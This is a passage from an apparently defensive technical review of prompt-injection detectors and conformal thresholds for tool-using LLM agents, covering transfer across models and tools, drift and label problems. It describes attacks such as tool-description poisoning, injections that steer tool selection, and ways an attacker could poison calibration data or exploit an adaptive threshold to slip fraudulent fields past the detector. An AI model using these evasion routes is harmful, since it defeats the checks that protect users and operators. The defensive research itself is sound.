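Fomin compared the two methods on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as it reads a text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ROC-AUC was 0.996 under the standard method and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance that a random harmless text scores higher than a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the ROC-AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower when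 the test dataset was left out.

On the six datasets with an official test set, accuracy at a fixed threshold fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points. The largest drop, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on a dataset that was half attacks, where guessing would give 50%. These comparisons are approximate because the two methods used different samples from each dataset.

This is partly because a probe can learn to recognise the source of a text. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so knowing the source is enough to classify the text. A probe that learns to associate the format of one email collection with safety will do well on more emails from that collection but may do badly on other emails. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify the source of a text 86% to 97% of the time, depending on which activations it used and how it represented them. Recognising sources can't explain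 the whole gap, however, because there was also a gap of 12.5 points on a group of datasets that each contained both attacks and harmless texts.

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none closed the gap. Removing the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, so information that identifies a source seems to overlap with information that identifies an attack.

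Goehausen and Sousa also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on 16 public benchmarks. Gate did much worse than average on ILION-Bench, which they attribute to the role-playing structure of its prompts. ILION-Bench was Gate's weakest dataset under the standard method too, with an F1 of 74.6%, compared with 97.4% for all datasets combined. Both figures use a single threshold chosen to keep overall false alarms to 1%.

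Some of Gate's weaker results came from that shared threshold. On BIPIA, a threshold chosen for that dataset alone raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. Goehausen and Sousa warn that such gains are somewhat too high, because they chose the threshold and measured F1 on the same texts, and had only 125 of them. Even so, the gain contrasts with Biswas's results, where recalibration made the detectors miss more BIPIA attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that Gate had trained on other BIPIA texts and could already rank texts from that dataset well.

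An average over held-out datasets can also hide how unpredictable the individual results are. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of the training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.99 under the standard method.

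## Does a threshold carry over to another model or to unseen tools?

A frozen threshold can keep working on another model or with new tools, but no guarantee covers those cases. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, frozen role-specific thresholds stayed within a 2% budget for target fields whether the model, the attack or the tools changed. With the new tools, however, the defence also blocked or changed 42% of harmless fields.

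### Why a new model changes the scores

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its invoice agent but keeps the same detector. The detector scores what the model writes into each field, so its scores can change with the model. If the old model copied account numbers exactly from the email and the new one removes the spaces or adds a country code, the values resemble the email less and their provenance scores fall. The new model may also paraphrase payment references that the old one copied, or fill in optional fields that the old one left empty.

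Different attacks also work on different models, which changes how many fields an attacker alters. Without a defence, the attacker altered at least one high-risk field in 57.1% of attacked runs on GPT-4o, but in only 0.7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

This difference can make a frozen threshold dangerous. If a defender calibrates on a model that rarely follows injected text, there may be so few altered fields that the calibration rule allows everything. If the next model puts the attacker's value in a third of its target fields, the threshold lets all of them through. Moving from a model that often follows injected text to one that rarely does is safer, but the strict threshold needed for the first model keeps blocking genuine account numbers even though few attacks now succeed.

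Even an update to the same model can change its behaviour. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to resist injections. Two standard training methods noticeably shifted its word choices on questions that contained no attack, and the resulting models sometimes stopped partway through legitimate tasks. In one example, the original model found a verification code in a tool result and used it to change a password, while the retrained model asked the user for the code.

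The paper's own method trains the model to give the same responses whether or not an injection is present. It kept the model's word choices much closer to the original and reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. But a drop that large changes the mix of altered and clean fields, so a threshold calibrated before the update would need recalibrating to keep its guarantee.

### Eight frozen transfers

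Rahman and colleagues calibrated thresholds under one set of conditions and applied them unchanged to eight others with a different model or attack. They kept the usual 20 random splits and 2% violation budget for targets. Compliance is the share of tests in which the violation rate for targets stayed within that budget.

| Defence | Compliance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, separate thresholds by role | 100% | 0 points |
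| Imitation of PACT (per-argument version) | 61% | 33 points |
| Imitation of FIDES | 48% | 48 points |

Role-specific thresholds let through no altered target fields in any condition. The PACT imitation let through 1.5% on average, which is below the budget, and stayed within the budget in six of the eight conditions. Six of eight is a higher share than 61%, probably because a condition that passes on average can still fail on some splits. The standard deviation for the FIDES imitation is close to the maximum possible, so its results were mostly near 0% or 100%.

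The eight conditions combine changes of attack with changes of model, so the 100% doesn't isolate the effect of a new model. Each condition also had only 725 to 1,346 test fields. If about 12% of these were targets, as in the data overall, each condition had roughly 90 to 160 targets. Zero violations in 90 independent fields would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.3% at 95% confidence.

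### Separate roles or conformal calibration?

Unlike a simple fixed threshold, the role-specific method treats each role separately and uses the conformal rule. Rahman and colleagues tested each combination of these two features on the same eight transfers, then recalibrated the role thresholds on labelled cases from the new conditions.

| Thresholds | Compliance | Worst violation rate, averaged over splits |
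|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | | |
| One for all fields, fixed | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| One for all fields, conformal | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| One for each role, fixed | 100% | 0.0% |
| One for each role, conformal | 100% | 0.0% |
| **Recalibrated** | | |
| One for each role, fixed | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| One for each role, conformal | 97.5% | 0.8% |

The gain in these transfers comes from separating the roles, not from the conformal rule. With frozen thresholds, the conformal rule made no difference when the roles were separate, and it did slightly worse than the fixed version with a single threshold.

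Separation helps because the defender can be strict about targets without being equally strict about message bodies. The single conformal threshold was probably also looser from the start, because Rahman and colleagues report a 10% budget for baselines that control overall risk, compared with 2% for targets.

### Why recalibration lowered compliance

Recalibration restores the formal guarantee, but compliance fell from 100% to 97.5%, meaning that 4 of the 160 tests (eight conditions with 20 splits each) went over budget.

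The most likely cause is a looser threshold. The frozen thresholds let nothing through, so they may have been stricter than the new conditions required. The conformal rule selects the most permissive threshold that meets the budget, so recalibration may have loosened the thresholds and used some of the remaining budget. The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so some splits can exceed 2% even when the method works as intended. If the thresholds had used the whole budget, far more than four tests would probably have failed.

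Rahman and colleagues report neither the thresholds nor the over-intervention for these tests, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, over-intervention should have fallen after recalibration. Chance may also have contributed, because cases used for recalibration cannot be used for testing, and a rate measured on fewer fields is more likely to cross 2% through random variation. With 50 target fields, one violation is exactly 2% and two are 4%.

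The conformal rule did help after recalibration, since the fixed role thresholds failed 17 of the 160 tests. The "+ 1" in the conformal rule would explain the difference if those thresholds matched the observed violation rate to the budget. With 150 target fields and a 2% budget, matching the rate allows three violations, while the conformal rule allows two. Rahman and colleagues also report a lead of 36.2 percentage points over what appears to be a recalibrated single threshold, so new labels alone did not make up for using one threshold for all roles.

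### Testing on an unseen tool suite

New tools bring new argument names and new kinds of data. To test the effect of these changes, Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four suites and tested on the fourth, for example calibrating on workspace, Slack and travel tasks and testing on banking. They left out each suite in turn for each of six models, which gave 24 conditions, and again used a 2% budget for targets and frozen thresholds.

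| Defence | Conditions within budget | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of PACT (one fixed threshold) | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Conformal, one threshold for all fields | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed, separate thresholds by role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal, separate thresholds by role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Separating the roles was not enough here, because the fixed role thresholds failed in five of the 24 conditions. The conformal role thresholds passed in all 24, but they also blocked or changed nine more of every 100 harmless fields than the fixed ones did, so their advantage may come from being stricter. Strictness still has to be applied to the right fields, since the single conformal threshold affected 38.6% of harmless fields and failed in half the conditions.

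The role-specific conformal thresholds met the budget in ten more conditions than the PACT imitation, but they also interfered with 33 more of every 100 harmless fields. An agent would be hard to use if its defence interfered with 42% of harmless fields, unless the defence could usually replace them with correct trusted values.

The full score of 24 is an observed result, and the conformal guarantee from the first three suites doesn't extend to the fourth. The proof requires the new field to be exchangeable with the calibration fields, but a bank account number isn't interchangeable with a Slack channel or a hotel name. The total variation bound would add an unknown distance to the budget. A defender who wants a 2% guarantee on a new suite needs at least 49 labelled target fields from that suite.

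One could treat the four suites as exchangeable, as if drawn at random from a large collection. Each suite would then count as one calibration case, and calibrating on three suites can't certify a budget below 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. All six models also used the same suites, so the 24 conditions contain only four examples of unfamiliar tools, and one research team designed all four.

### Assigning roles to unfamiliar fields

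The defence needs the role of each field before it can apply a role-specific threshold to a new tool. Rahman and colleagues don't describe any software that identifies the roles in the unseen suite, so their test probably started with the correct roles.

Fan and colleagues explain that PACT does this step automatically by reading the tool's name, the names and data types of its arguments, and their descriptions. In clear cases, fixed rules label a recipient or an account as a target and a password as a credential. An ambiguous name such as "filter" gets a cautious role unless the description makes its purpose clear, and PACT blocks when the specification is missing. Because of this caution, some errors lead to needless blocking instead of missed attacks.

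Fan and colleagues' 87.1% accuracy covers all roles, but mistaking a target for content is much worse than the reverse. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) counted the dangerous errors separately in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, their software missed 25.9% of those that decide whom or what an action can reach. A missed argument skips the strict check. Their defence, IntentFlow, stopped all 134 attacks on such arguments in a synthetic benchmark, but they had declared the roles in that benchmark by hand.

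Suppose attackers have altered a third of an agent's target fields, and the defence allows every target it fails to recognise. If it misses 25.9% of targets, and these misses are unrelated to the attacks, the violation rate is about 8.6% even if the threshold stops every other attack. That is more than four times a 2% budget. The conformal guarantee can't prevent this because it covers only the fields that the software labels as targets.

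Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by adding errors to the roles:

| Share of role labels that are wrong | Violation rate, role-specific conformal thresholds | Violation rate, imitation of PACT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 9.7% |

Role-specific thresholds kept an advantage, but with 30% of the labels wrong, their measured rate was well over a 2% budget. The measured rates were lower than the 3.3% and 10% predicted by the simple calculation above, perhaps because some mislabelled targets ended up in another role with a strict threshold.

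Errors on real tools may do more harm than random ones, because software that misreads a field's name or description will probably repeat the mistake in every call to that tool. A person could remove many of these errors by checking the roles once, when the company connects the tool.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

The descriptions used to assign roles come from the tool's author, who may be the attacker. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface, and the model reads the tools' descriptions before it decides which tool to call. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a description, so the model can read them before it opens any email.

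*MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 agents with poisoned tool descriptions on real MCP servers, and the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on several models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *MCP-ITP* (2026) notes that poisoned tools can also make an agent fill in the wrong parameters, which are the values a field detector has to check.

A threshold calibrated on poisoned emails may not suit attacks in tool descriptions. *MCPTox* found that almost no ordinary injection texts worked when moved into tool descriptions, so successful poisoned descriptions probably look different from the attacks in most calibration sets. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared identical injected text in tool results and in tool descriptions and found that an agent's resistance depends on the location, so a test that covers only one location can misjudge the risk.

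Unseen tools pose a particular problem for the provenance score. Rahman and colleagues describe untrusted text as web pages, emails and retrieved documents. If a defence doesn't also count tool descriptions as untrusted text, an account number planted in a description won't resemble the text it is compared with, and its score will be too low. A malicious author could also describe a destination field as a harmless note, hoping the software will classify it as content.

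Another kind of attack makes the agent choose the wrong tool. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, optimised tool descriptions so that an agent would prefer the attacker's tool to genuine ones. They had no access to the target system and developed the attack on a substitute. With Llama 3.3 70B as the substitute, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4o. Field thresholds would not help against this attack because they don't cover the choice of tool.

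Detectors did poorly on these descriptions too. A perplexity detector that flagged fewer than 1% of genuine descriptions missed 86% of the malicious ones written without gradients. Shi and colleagues point out that a malicious tool can change its description after approval, so reviewing it once isn't enough. A defender would need to keep a copy of the approved description and review the tool again whenever its description changes.

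### Evidence from newer models and other tools

Attacks transfer unevenly between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that beat the most robust models transferred to others at rates of 44% to 81%, while those that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, although they generalised well across tasks on the same model.

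A defender who collects calibration attacks on a weak model may have few that would work on a stronger one. Attackers can also train on the stronger model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attacker models on a single tool suite, and they remained effective on other suites, on another benchmark and against other target models, including models in the GPT-5.6 family.

The same detector can protect one model much better than another. In the AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 34.7% to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 16.5% to 10.5% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell more with DeepSeek, from 89.5% to 45.6%.

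Defences other than detectors can also behave differently across models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that strengthening the model's instructions was the most effective single defence it tested, but the effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. Classifiers built to screen chat conversations also transferred poorly to attacks placed in an agent's environment.

New tools caused even larger changes. Ma and colleagues ran the same defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose suites cover software projects, shopping and everyday tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were:

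| Defence | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: adaptive attack succeeds | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 19.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

AgentDyn is harder even without a defence, but that doesn't explain why ProtectAI and Progent fail so badly on it. ProtectAI's classifier removes every sentence it flags. On the new tools, the agent could do almost nothing with this defence in place, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. Progent's limits on tool calls had barely reduced the agent's performance on AgentDojo, so their failure on AgentDyn shows that rules, like thresholds, can fail to carry over. Ma and colleagues did not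 run CaMeL on AgentDyn, because it needs extensive policies written for each suite.

ROPE carried over best. It blocks a call when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of from the user, regardless of how suspicious the text looks. Several researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

None of these studies moved a calibrated field threshold from one model to another, and the six models that Rahman and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025. Some newer models resist fixed attacks far better. In the AutoDojo tests, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on an undefended GPT-4o-mini, but 6.9% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. On a model as resistant as Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent could meet a 2% budget against that attack with no defence, so compliance would be little evidence that the threshold works.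 A useful test on such models would use attacks that still succeed against them and report the attack-conditional violation rate and over-intervention as well as compliance.

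## What happens when the detector is noisy or conditions drift?

A frozen threshold can become unsuitable for the fields it screens even if the model and tools stay the same. In simulations by Rahman and colleagues, increasing noise in the detector's scores raised the violation rate under a single frozen threshold from 1.7% to 5.7%, against a budget of 2%. With a separate threshold for each role, the rate stayed at or below 1.0%, and recalibrating those thresholds lowered it further. But recalibration needs fresh labels, which can arrive late, go missing or come from the attacker.

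### Four sources of change

| Source of change | Example in the invoice case | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the scores | A faster but less accurate similarity measure | Some fields cross the threshold in each direction |
| Errors in the labels | A clerk records a fraudulent account number as genuine | The defender sets the threshold from wrong counts |
| Gradual change in ordinary traffic | Suppliers adopt a new invoice format | The defence blocks more or fewer genuine fields |
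| Change driven by an attacker | Thieves copy an email that worked last month | Attacks move below the threshold |

Label errors are harmful in both directions. If clerks record a random 20% of violations as clean, a defence that appears to meet a 2% violation budget may have a true rate of 2.5%.

The opposite mistake can do more harm when attacks are rare. Suppose a defender has 1,000 labelled account numbers, ten of them fraudulent, and clerks wrongly mark 3% of the genuine ones as fraudulent. About 40 numbers are now labelled fraudulent, and a 2% budget lets the defence miss 19 of them. Even if the detector scores every real fraud above every genuine number, the defence must block the ten real frauds and 11 of the 30 mislabelled numbers. If the mislabelled numbers are typical of genuine ones, it will block roughly 37% of all genuine numbers.

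### How noise lets attacks through

Suppose 60 of 199 account numbers are fraudulent and the defender has fixed the threshold at 0.45. Three of the fraudulent numbers score 0.21, 0.34 and 0.38, and the other 57 all score 0.60. The table shows what happens when the detector adds normally distributed noise to every score.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Fraudulent numbers allowed, on average | Violation rate |
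|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 6.4 | 3.2% |
| 0.20 | 15.1 | 7.6% |

The noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but it lets in far more attacks than it keeps out, because calibration leaves many attacks above the threshold and few below it. In the last row, the noise moves about 13 of the 57 blocked attacks below the threshold and, on average, fewer than one of the other three above it.

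Recalibration would restore the original violation rate by lowering the threshold to about 0.23. The defence would then block a genuine account number with a noise-free score of 0.30 about 64% of the time, although it never blocked that number before.

### Adding noise in nine stages

In one test, Rahman and colleagues varied the noise level and recalibrated the role-specific conformal thresholds each time. These thresholds met a 2% budget in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 63% for a single frozen threshold. When they recalibrated the single threshold too, the role-specific ones still led by 28.7 percentage points. The role-specific thresholds had also led in the transfers to other models.

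They also simulated gradual drift by increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.40 in nine stages, using four models:

| Thresholds | Violation rate for targets | Stages within the 2% budget |
|---|---|---|
| One for all fields, frozen | 1.7%, rising to 5.7% | 1 of 9 |
| One for each role, frozen | 0.5% to 1.0% | 9 of 9 |
| One for each role, recalibrated at each stage | 0.1% to 0.5% | 9 of 9 |

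The frozen role thresholds surprisingly held under noise of 0.40, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because they were very strict. Suppose an attacker has altered a third of the target fields, all with the same score. A 1% violation rate then means allowing only 3% of the altered fields. With normally distributed noise of 0.40, the threshold would have to be about 0.75 below the altered fields' noise-free score, and a threshold that low would probably block most genuine fields too.

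This simulation covers a detector that becomes less precise, not an attacker who pushes scores downwards.

### Recalibrating when the distance reaches 0.41

To avoid unnecessary recalibration, Rahman and colleagues propose that the defender score recent runs and use them to estimate the total variation distance between the old and new target fields. The defender recalibrates when this distance is close to the value at which the frozen threshold would exceed its budget. That value is about 0.41 in their estimate for fixed role thresholds with a 2% budget.

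Their own results give this number little support. In the nine-stage test, which also used four models and a 2% budget, the violation rate for the fixed role thresholds never exceeded 1.0%. Both findings could hold if the 1.0% is an average and the 0.41 comes from individual splits that did worse. But the correlation between distance and violation rate was only 0.10 for fixed role thresholds and 0.19 for the single threshold. Squared, these correlations mean that a straight-line relationship with distance accounts for about 1% and 4% of the variation in the violation rate, so a defender who knew the distance would still know very little about whether the threshold was failing.

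The distance is also hard to measure. If a defender takes two samples of 150 fields from the same distribution and sorts the scores into 20 equally likely bins, the measured distance between the samples will average about 0.20 from sampling error alone, which is half the distance that is supposed to trigger recalibration.

The rule can fail completely against an attacker. An attacker who moves 3% of all target fields from above the threshold to below it adds three percentage points to the violation rate, which breaks a 2% budget. If nothing else changes, the distance rises by only 0.03. This is consistent with the total variation bound, but a rule that triggers only at 0.41 would not detect the attack.

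### Detectors over ten months

Simulated noise can't show how fast real attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and didn't update it, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the earlier prompts, and in the other, the detector labelled each new week's prompts itself and training treated those labels as correct. Both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to detect most of this week's.

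This is easier than defending an agent for several reasons. Piet and colleagues made most of the jailbreaks by combining 76 texts from one website with different harmful requests. They sampled the texts according to the site's popularity votes, so the detector had a limited number of patterns to learn. Users typed these jailbreaks, and the paper assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

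They expect self-labelling to fail when a completely new kind of attack appears, since the detector would label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. Their second method, active monitoring, tests whether a suspected jailbreak also works on other requests. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches ten other harmful requests to it, and counts how many types of harm appear in the new answers. Five or more types indicate a jailbreak that works across many kinds of request. Active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of about 1%. This is worse than the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed.

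A detector's own labels can't be used to calibrate its threshold, because if the detector labels everything it allows as harmless, the measured violation rate is zero by definition. Recalibrating after each weekly retraining would therefore require new, independently labelled cases.

Malware researchers faced similar drift earlier. Transcend, a 2017 system, compares each new program with known examples of the class that a classifier has assigned to it. If the program fits that class worse than nearly all the known examples, Transcend treats the classification as unreliable and can refer the program to an analyst. It ranks scores the same way conformal prediction does, but uses the ranking to warn of drift rather than to guarantee a limit on errors.

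### Weighting past runs by similarity

When conditions change gradually, some old cases remain more relevant than others. ToolChain-CRC, the whole-run method by Opoku and Banahene, gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones:

weight of run *i* = exp(−dᵢ/h) / Σ exp(−dₖ/h).

Here dᵢ is the distance between run *i* and the current runs, based on features such as the request, the retrieved text and the tool calls. A smaller *h* concentrates the weight on the closest runs.

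Concentrating the weight leaves less evidence behind the threshold, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 100 equally weighted runs, n_eff is 100. If ten of them share 90% of the weight equally and the other 90 share the rest equally, n_eff falls to about 12.

The guarantee for this method rests on an assumption that similar runs carry similar risk. With high probability, the risk is then at most

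α + L × W,

where W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L is the fastest rate at which risk can change with that distance. The measured risk must also be below the target by a margin of

√(ln(m/δ) / (2 × n_eff)),

where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the permitted chance of error.

That margin is large. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, a 2% failure budget needs an effective sample of about 9,500 runs before any threshold qualifies, even if no failures get through. In a test with a running agent, the effective sample size averaged 321 and the failure budget was 8%. With more than three candidate thresholds, the margin for a sample of that size exceeds 8% at 95% confidence, so the theorem probably couldn't have certified a threshold in that test.

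The measured results in that test were better than the guarantee. After the drift, a fixed whole-run threshold had a risk of 22.9%, while ToolChain-CRC had 5.5%. But ToolChain-CRC intervened in 86.4% of runs, and it defines risk as the share of all runs that were accepted failures. If that share was 5.5%, about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The agent had little chance of doing well, because retrieval failed in 91% of the drifted tasks.

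In another test, Opoku and Banahene also estimated L and W from data and got a median total margin of 67.5 percentage points. The actual risk was 0.3%, with interventions in 97.7% of runs. They present this margin as a warning that the calibration data have become less relevant, and recommend collecting new runs or intervening more often.

The similarity assumption suits fraud poorly. Two invoice runs can match in every respect except the account number, yet one pays the supplier while the other pays a thief. An attacker who imitates ordinary invoices could shift the weight towards honest runs, which would lower the measured risk and loosen the threshold.

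### Adjusting the threshold after every result

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need similar past cases. In this method, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the defender keeps a working budget α(t) and uses it to set the next threshold. After each case, the defender updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

In a field defence, err(t) is 1 if an altered field got through and 0 otherwise. The constant γ sets the size of each adjustment, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With α at 2%, each violation lowers the working budget by 0.49 percentage points and each safe result raises it by 0.01 points, so it takes 49 safe results to cancel one violation.

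If the working budget falls below zero, the defence blocks everything. No violation can follow, so the budget rises again and can never fall below −γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

number of violations = αT + (α(1) − α(T+1)) / γ ≤ αT + (α(1) + γ) / γ.

If the working budget starts at 2%, the total can't be more than five above 2% of cases. This holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an attacker who sees every threshold. It protects the defender much better than a frozen threshold does, provided the defender learns each result before setting the next threshold.

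But a long-run average permits bursts of missed attacks. Suppose 10,000 payments pass without an attack. Each adds 0.01 points, so the working budget rises from 2% to 102% and the defence allows everything. A thief whose fields score low enough could then get about 200 fraudulent payments through in a row, and the average over the whole period would still be about 2%. In forecasting, the method's original use, an overly generous budget soon produces errors that correct it, but a defence makes no such errors while nobody is attacking, so the budget keeps rising.

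The defender can limit such bursts by never letting the working budget exceed 2%. The same sum then applies to every stretch of T cases, so no stretch can contain more than 0.02T + 5 violations. The cap lets the defence become stricter than its original calibration but never looser, so it can't take advantage of a better detector or easier conditions.

The guarantee also does not depend on how well the detector works. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift*, a 2025 extension of the method, explains that long-run coverage depends only on the record of successes and failures that drives the updates.

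Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on stock volatility with a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed method's coverage for Fannie Mae fell well below the target, while the adaptive method's stayed close to it. Markets suit the adaptive method because each day's result arrives promptly and nobody is moving prices to defeat one forecaster's threshold. Gao, Wang and Yu applied the method to forecasts of AI agents' quality scores in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and then narrowed again, but no attacker was involved.

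Later methods try to control more than the long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. They imply limits on the error rate only if that rate changes smoothly with the working budget. Performative risk control needs a similar condition, which attackers can break by waiting for the threshold to loosen.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for controlling the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 10%, even when an adversary chooses the losses. This would help a company that measures loss in euros and fears one very large theft. It wouldn't prevent bursts of losses, because the calculation ignores the order in which they occur. If every violation counts as a loss of 1, the method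 adds little to an ordinary violation budget, because an average loss of 0.2 over the worst 10% of cases is the same as a 2% violation rate.

### Alarms for excess risk and lost exchangeability

A defender may prefer to keep a threshold until there is evidence that it has failed. ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm for this, based on a test supermartingale. It works like a gambler's balance that starts at 1 and grows when violations occur more often than the budget allows. If the true risk is within budget, the game isn't in the gambler's favour, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the alarm is set to go off at a balance of 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often the defender checks the balance.

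The alarm can be slow when the violation rate is only slightly over budget. For a 2% budget, one fair bet multiplies the balance by 5 after each violation and by 0.918 after each safe result. If the violation rate jumps to 10%, the balance typically reaches 100 after about 55 fields. If the rate rises only to 4%, even the best bet for that rate takes about 580 fields, and about 23 violations get through in that time.

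This alarm requires labels showing which fields were violations. A conformal test martingale doesn't, because it tests exchangeability directly. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Under exchangeability, and with ties broken at random, every rank is equally likely, so betting on low ranks gives no advantage. If drift makes 70% of new scores fall in the lower half of a large collection of old ones, the best bet on that half multiplies the starting stake by 100 after about 56 fields.

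Without labels, though, the test responds to any change in the scores, including one caused by a harmless new invoice format. It can also miss a rare attack. Suppose 1% of fields carry attacks that used to score in the upper half, and a new technique moves all of them to the lower half. The share of scores in the lower half rises from 50% to 51%, and the same kind of bet takes about 23,000 fields to reach 100. A test focused on the lowest scores could detect the change sooner if the attacks landed there, but the defender would have to anticipate that.

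Empty prediction sets are another warning that needs no labels. Li tested network-traffic classifiers on a different dataset from the one used to calibrate them. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets never contained the true label, even where the classifier's first choice was right 78% of the time. The correct label often ranked first but still fitted too poorly to pass the threshold. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator would notice at once. An attack that successfully imitates harmless text would not trigger this warning, because its set would contain the label "harmless".

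### Late and missing labels

In the invoice case, the company may learn of a fraud only when the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. If that takes six weeks, each recalibration uses attacks that are at least six weeks old. Adaptive conformal inference also loses its protection against bursts during the delay, because every fraud counts as a safe result until someone reports it. Frauds that nobody discovers are counted as safe permanently. If the company finds only half of all frauds, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%.

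Blocked fields often have no label, because nobody investigates a payment that didn't happen. The missing labels matter less if the defender only wants to tighten the threshold, because a stricter threshold would also block these fields, so they can't count as allowed violations whatever their true labels are. To loosen the threshold, the defender has to know how many of the blocked fields were attacks. One solution is to investigate a random tenth of them and count each result ten times, though this makes the estimate noisier. A label-conditional budget always needs such checks, because it depends on the total number of attacked fields, including the blocked ones.

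### Poisoned calibration data

Rahman and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the calibration data. This is reasonable for a fixed collection that the defender built, but less reasonable when the defender recalibrates on recent traffic, because attackers write some of that traffic.

An attacker can loosen a threshold even when every label is correct. With 199 account numbers and a 2% budget, the conformal rule allows three violations. If the attacker sends 200 honest invoices with correct account numbers, the calibration set grows to 399 and the rule allows seven. Calibrating only on attacked fields prevents this, but the attacker can respond by sending obvious attacks that the detector scores very high. With 60 attacked fields and the same 2% budget, the rule allows no violations, but adding 90 obvious attacks raises the limit to two. In the earlier example, where the lowest-scoring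 attacks were at 0.21, 0.34 and 0.38, the threshold would rise from just below 0.21 to just below 0.38.

The attacker can also disrupt the system by tightening the threshold. When the rule allows no violations, a single labelled attack with a score of 0.01 forces the threshold below 0.01, and the defence then blocks almost everything.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the influence of planted cases by splitting the calibration set. Their method works as follows:

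1. A fixed function of each case's content assigns it to one of several parts.
2. The defender calibrates a separate threshold on each part.
3. The parts vote on each new case, and the method includes a label only if enough of them include it.

For a defence with five parts and a 2% budget for missed attacks, the formula requires at least four parts to flag a field before the defence blocks it. One planted case affects only one part. To get a fraudulent account number through, an attacker has to corrupt two parts if all five would have flagged it, but only one if four would have. The method also splits the training data and trains a separate classifier on each part.

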